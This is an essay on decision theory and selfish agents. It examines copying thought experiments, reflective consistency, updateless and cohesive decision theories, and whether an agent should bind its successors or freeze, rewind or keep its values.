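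The envelope also separates a change in concern from a change in ranking, which happen together if the chooser knows its role as soon as it wakes. On Schwarz's view, the egoist preferred B because it had a stake in both successors. It had no uncertainty, so further facts wouldn't have changed its mind. The successor with the sealed envelope prefers B because it doesn't know which successor it is, so reading the card can change its mind. Its concern had already narrowed to one person at the fork, and reading the card changed only its ranking.

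If Saunders and Wallace are right, the egoist was already like someone holding a sealed envelope, and its concern may never have narrowed. The chooser would then have switched from B to A only because it learned which copy it was. That alone wouldn't make the chooser consistent, just as following a fixed rule doesn't make the hyperbolic discounter consistent.

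## What the wish to bind one's copies shows

The egoist can foresee that the chooser will take A and would prefer that it take B, whether the chooser has learned something or stopped caring about someone. Wei Dai argued that an egoist able to rewrite itself would therefore become some other kind of agent before the fork. An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it would not choose to replace its values or its way of deciding. The egoist is not reflectively consistent, because rewriting itself would raise its successors' total pleasure from 1 unit to 2.

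### Three designs for a selfish agent

*Where do selfish values come from?* compares three designs for a selfish agent. The first, Wei Dai's egoist, is perception-based, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward across every computable environment that could be producing its observations. The fixed-description agent keeps the description of itself that it was created with. The narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone but stops caring about anyone who hasn't shared its observations.

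Wei Dai finds only the fixed-description agent reflectively consistent. The other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although before the coin toss they would have wanted to commit to paying. When a reader doubted that AIXI would refuse, Wei Dai simplified it to an agent that considers two environments, one for heads and one for tails, each with probability one half. Once this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1 and keeps its money. Another commenter objected that AIXI can't recognise a copy of itself, because AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable environments. The copying case therefore needs a perception-based egoist that understands copying better than AIXI does.

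Counterfactual mugging is also a poor test of selfishness. Suppose a woman gives all her money to charity and updates her beliefs in the ordinary way. Before the toss, she would commit to paying, because the charity can expect to gain from it. After tails, she would rather the charity kept its money. So she isn't reflectively consistent either, though she has no selfish values. But in the copying case she would favour B both before and after the fork, so that case better isolates the effect of selfishness.

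One commenter suggested that a narrowing agent might be learning its values rather than changing them. It would have a fixed goal, "selfishness", and would discover from observations whom the goal covers. Such an agent would want to learn which successor it is, so it would not want to freeze its current best guess. But it would still want to bind the chooser to B, whatever the chooser learns, because it prefers B as long as it thinks it is equally likely to be either successor.

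Wei Dai doubts that human selfishness can begin with a fixed description, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. People may be perception-based or narrowing agents, or they may have started out that way and since turned themselves into fixed-description agents.

### Why updateless decision theory has no place for "me"

Updateless decision theory, which abramdemski and JoshuaFox present as a response to dynamic inconsistency, rates whole policies from the starting point with a utility function of the form *u*(world). This function has no input for who is choosing or when, so if the history in which the chooser takes B has higher utility before the fork, it still has higher utility after it.

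The theory prevents the reversal by ruling out the preferences that cause it. It doesn't explain how an agent could keep those preferences and avoid the conflict. Wei Dai later said that he had not entirely intended to exclude indexical values and didn't know how to add them back without losing the theory's attractions.

In 2023 he clarified that an updateless agent can give its copies different weights, as long as the weights never change in response to what it observes. Suppose an agent gives a weight of ¾ to whichever successor has its original body and ¼ to the duplicate. If the successor in the original body becomes the chooser, A is worth ¾ and B is worth ½, so the agent plans A and the chooser takes it. If the duplicate becomes the chooser, A is worth ¼ and B is worth 1½, so the agent plans B and the duplicate takes it, although it will feel none of the pleasure. The duplicate puts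 the other successor first because the agent did so before the fork, so it isn't selfish in the ordinary sense.

### Binding rivals and strangers

The egoist would bind the chooser because it expects the chooser to act against its wishes. People often want to bind others for the same reason. Anna would bind Boris to resign their chess game, and a shopkeeper might like to bind the shop across the street to close on Saturdays. Before drawing lots, Ruth would bind Tom to take B if he won. After the fork, the other successor would also bind the chooser to B, for the sake of the same 2 units. Nobody would infer from this that the other successor had inconsistent preferences.

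The egoist would keep its present ranking, though a critic can reply that it would replace its own values, whereas Anna would leave hers alone. If the egoist adopted a fixed description that fitted both successors, it would still prefer B to A and would give up only the rule that is about to narrow its concern. It would be equally satisfied with a device that altered only the chooser, or with a machine that removed option A.

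This reply is awkward for anyone who thinks that the selfish preference stays fixed, because on that view the rule *is* the preference, and one unchanging preference then gives its holder a reason to remove it. This need not be incoherent, since ordinary desires can do the same. Someone who badly wants to fall asleep, for example, may fall asleep more easily after taking a pill that removes the desire. An outsider can also give someone a good reason to change a harmless preference, as when a rich eccentric offers a million dollars to anyone who stops liking coffee.

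People can want to bind themselves even when their preferences never change. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses a case called Satan's Apple, devised by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units.

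Taking the piece in front of her makes Eve slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces taken into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. She would have liked to bind herself to stop after the first hundred. Yet her preferences among the possible outcomes stayed the same throughout.

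Conversely, an agent may foresee a reversal and not wish to prevent it. Binding the chooser gains the egoist 1 unit in total. If rewriting itself used up more than that, the egoist would not do it, and the chooser would still take A. A different selfish agent might not want to bind its successors because it places some value on their freedom to look after themselves. A wish to bind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference reversal. In the copying case, the payoffs already show that the egoist and the chooser rank A and B differently, and the wish adds no evidence of inconsistency.

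### Rules that recommend themselves

Reflective consistency resembles a test that Meacham takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A decision rule is self-recommending if, by its own standard, no other way of choosing is better than following the rule.

Meacham does not expect a rule to pass this test when an agent foresees that her utilities will change. Suppose a woman values only the happiness of sentient beings but believes she will later value only money. She now prefers a life spent promoting happiness to the life she will lead by maximising expected utility at each moment. This does not count against the rule, because her later choices will serve different utilities. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who expect their utilities to stay the same, expect to update by conditionalisation and are almost certain to follow the rule.

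Whether this restriction excuses the egoist depends on how we describe its utilities. If we assign them to outcomes described from the outside, they change at the fork, and the egoist's wish to bind the chooser doesn't count against its decision rule. If they are first-person utilities that never change, the restriction doesn't excuse the egoist. So people who defend the chooser by saying that its preference stayed fixed can't use one of the easiest explanations of why the egoist wants to bind it.

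Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne suggest more generally that if a decision rule leads to trouble only when agents can't bind themselves, the inability is to blame rather than the rule. Meacham rejects this defence because it shows only that Eve would be fine in a different situation, where she could bind herself, while other rules could help her in her actual one.

Meacham's own example is "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start. She rates each strategy, meaning a plan for every decision she might face, by her initial credences and initial utilities:

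- value of a strategy = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (initial credence in the world if she follows the strategy) × (initial utility of the world)

At the fork, the initial utilities are the egoist's, so B is worth 2 and A is worth 1. The chooser should therefore take B, even though nobody bound it to do so.

But Meacham also gives a version that combines initial credences with *current* utilities. If the chooser's utilities changed at the fork, A is worth 1 and B 0, so this version recommends A. If the chooser has kept the same first-person utilities and originally had an even chance of being either successor, A is worth ½ and B 1, so this version recommends B. The two versions disagree only if the fork changed the agent's utilities as well as its information.

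Meacham considers why anyone should defer to an earlier state of mind, specifically to their initial credences, and answers that we should accept a cohesive theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This is a good answer in Eve's case, because Eve always wants to stay in Eden. It is less persuasive for the chooser, who doesn't want what the egoist wanted, and whose choice of A seems reasonable to many people.

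### Someone who made no commitment

Wei Dai has also acknowledged that a wish to bind one's later self may not settle what that self should do. In a later online exchange, he discussed a version of the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100, and the left box is free but may contain a bomb. A very reliable predictor has simulated you and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulated person took the right one.

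Suppose the simulated person also sees a bomb. Then when you see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are real or simulated. If you are simulated, your choice doesn't affect you, because the simulation ends as soon as you choose. If you are real, taking the left-hand box will kill you. So if you are selfish in the indexical sense, you will pay for the right-hand box.

The other participant in the exchange pointed out that, before opening her eyes, such a person would want to bind herself to take the left-hand box. The simulated person would then take it too, so the predictor would leave out the bomb and the real person would save $100. Perhaps paying seems correct only because she failed to make a useful commitment. Wei Dai agreed that she would want to commit herself, but he imagined her replying that she had not, and that paying was now rational given her selfish values. He wasn't sure how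 to answer her without showing that those values were wrong. The other participant agreed that paying would be rational.

The chooser can defend taking A in the same way. The egoist wanted to bind it to B but didn't, and if DiGiovanni is right about intentions, merely intending that the chooser take B was not enough. The egoist's wish therefore doesn't refute this defense. Kosoy's stronger claim, that failing to care about one's copies is irrational, would refute it if her case against such values succeeded.

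The other participant suggested that the person facing the bomb could adopt updateless decision theory from that moment on. Her new utility function would count only copies who had made no commitment and had seen the bomb. She would still pay for the right-hand box, but her values would never change again. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with this, except that she would no longer be selfish in the original way. Her new selfishness might seem alien to her, so she might want to think for much longer before adopting it. He also doubted that people can yet make such commitments binding.

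The chooser could do something similar by caring permanently about "the successor with the 'chooser' card". It would still take A. But suppose it discovers, before choosing, that it misread its card and the other successor is the chooser. An ordinary selfish agent would still want pleasure for itself, but this one would care only about the other successor, because that is who fits the description it adopted.

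### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

An agent that wants stable values still has to choose which values to hold. It could keep its current values or return to earlier ones. To see the difference, suppose a narrowing agent forks into East and West, and West later forks into West-1 and West-2. West-1 can give 1 unit of pleasure to itself, 2 to West-2, 3 to East or 4 to a stranger.

| Values that West-1 acts on | Whom they cover | West-1's choice |
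|---|---|---|
| Its own current values | West-1 | 1 unit for itself |
| West's values before the second fork | West-1 and West-2 | 2 units for West-2 |
| The original agent's values before the first fork | West-1, West-2 and East | 3 units for East |
| The values it started with, before any observation | Everyone | 4 units for the stranger |

West-1 could adopt any of these as its permanent values and be reflectively consistent afterwards. Reflective consistency is compatible with lasting concern for West-1 alone and with lasting concern for everyone, so it doesn't determine how selfish West-1 should be.

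*Where do selfish values come from?* argues that a narrowing AI would freeze its current values, because it would judge the change by those values and keeping them permanently would serve them best. People instead judge themselves by something Wei Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he admits is mysterious. A person might conclude that letting observations change her values was a mistake and try to undo it. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Or she might keep her unstable way of deciding because she values having one that doesn't feel too alien. Wei Dai did not choose among these options.

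A wish to bind one's successors supports freezing but gives little support to rewinding. The original agent would have wanted West-1 to go on caring about East, but West-1 doesn't want this. By its current values, rewinding would only make it give away pleasure it could keep, so it would need some other reason to treat the earlier values as better.

In 2024 Wei Dai wrote that his position was still essentially the same. He noted that agents able to rewrite themselves would often remove their indexical values, so most agents in the universe might eventually descend from ones that had done so. It seemed strange to him that indexical values could be philosophically correct if so few agents had them. His correspondent replied that those agents would have fixed values because their predecessors had bound them. Nobody had bound him, so he saw no reason to expect that the same values would be best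 for him. This is a good reply, because the number of agents with fixed values would depend on how many predecessors had wanted to bind their successors, which is a poor guide to whether an unbound agent is making a mistake.

Wei Dai also described how hard it is to decide which earlier self deserves this authority. Suppose a woman wants to think more about philosophy before giving up her current way of deciding. She resolves that if she eventually becomes updateless, she will choose policies using the beliefs she holds today. Later, she may realise that at fifteen she would have made the same resolution, using the beliefs she held then, if she had known about the idea. It seems an accident that she didn't know about it, so perhaps she should act as if she had made the resolution at fifteen.

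The other writer saw no mistake to correct, because he wasn't in the position of a hypothetical predecessor who might have preferred a different plan. Wei Dai thought the question remained open because people don't consciously run a decision theory with a definite utility function, so they can't settle it by working out what their theory recommends. West-1 faces the same difficulty. If it honours a commitment that West never made, it needs a reason not to honour one that the original agent never made, which would mean giving the 3 units to East.
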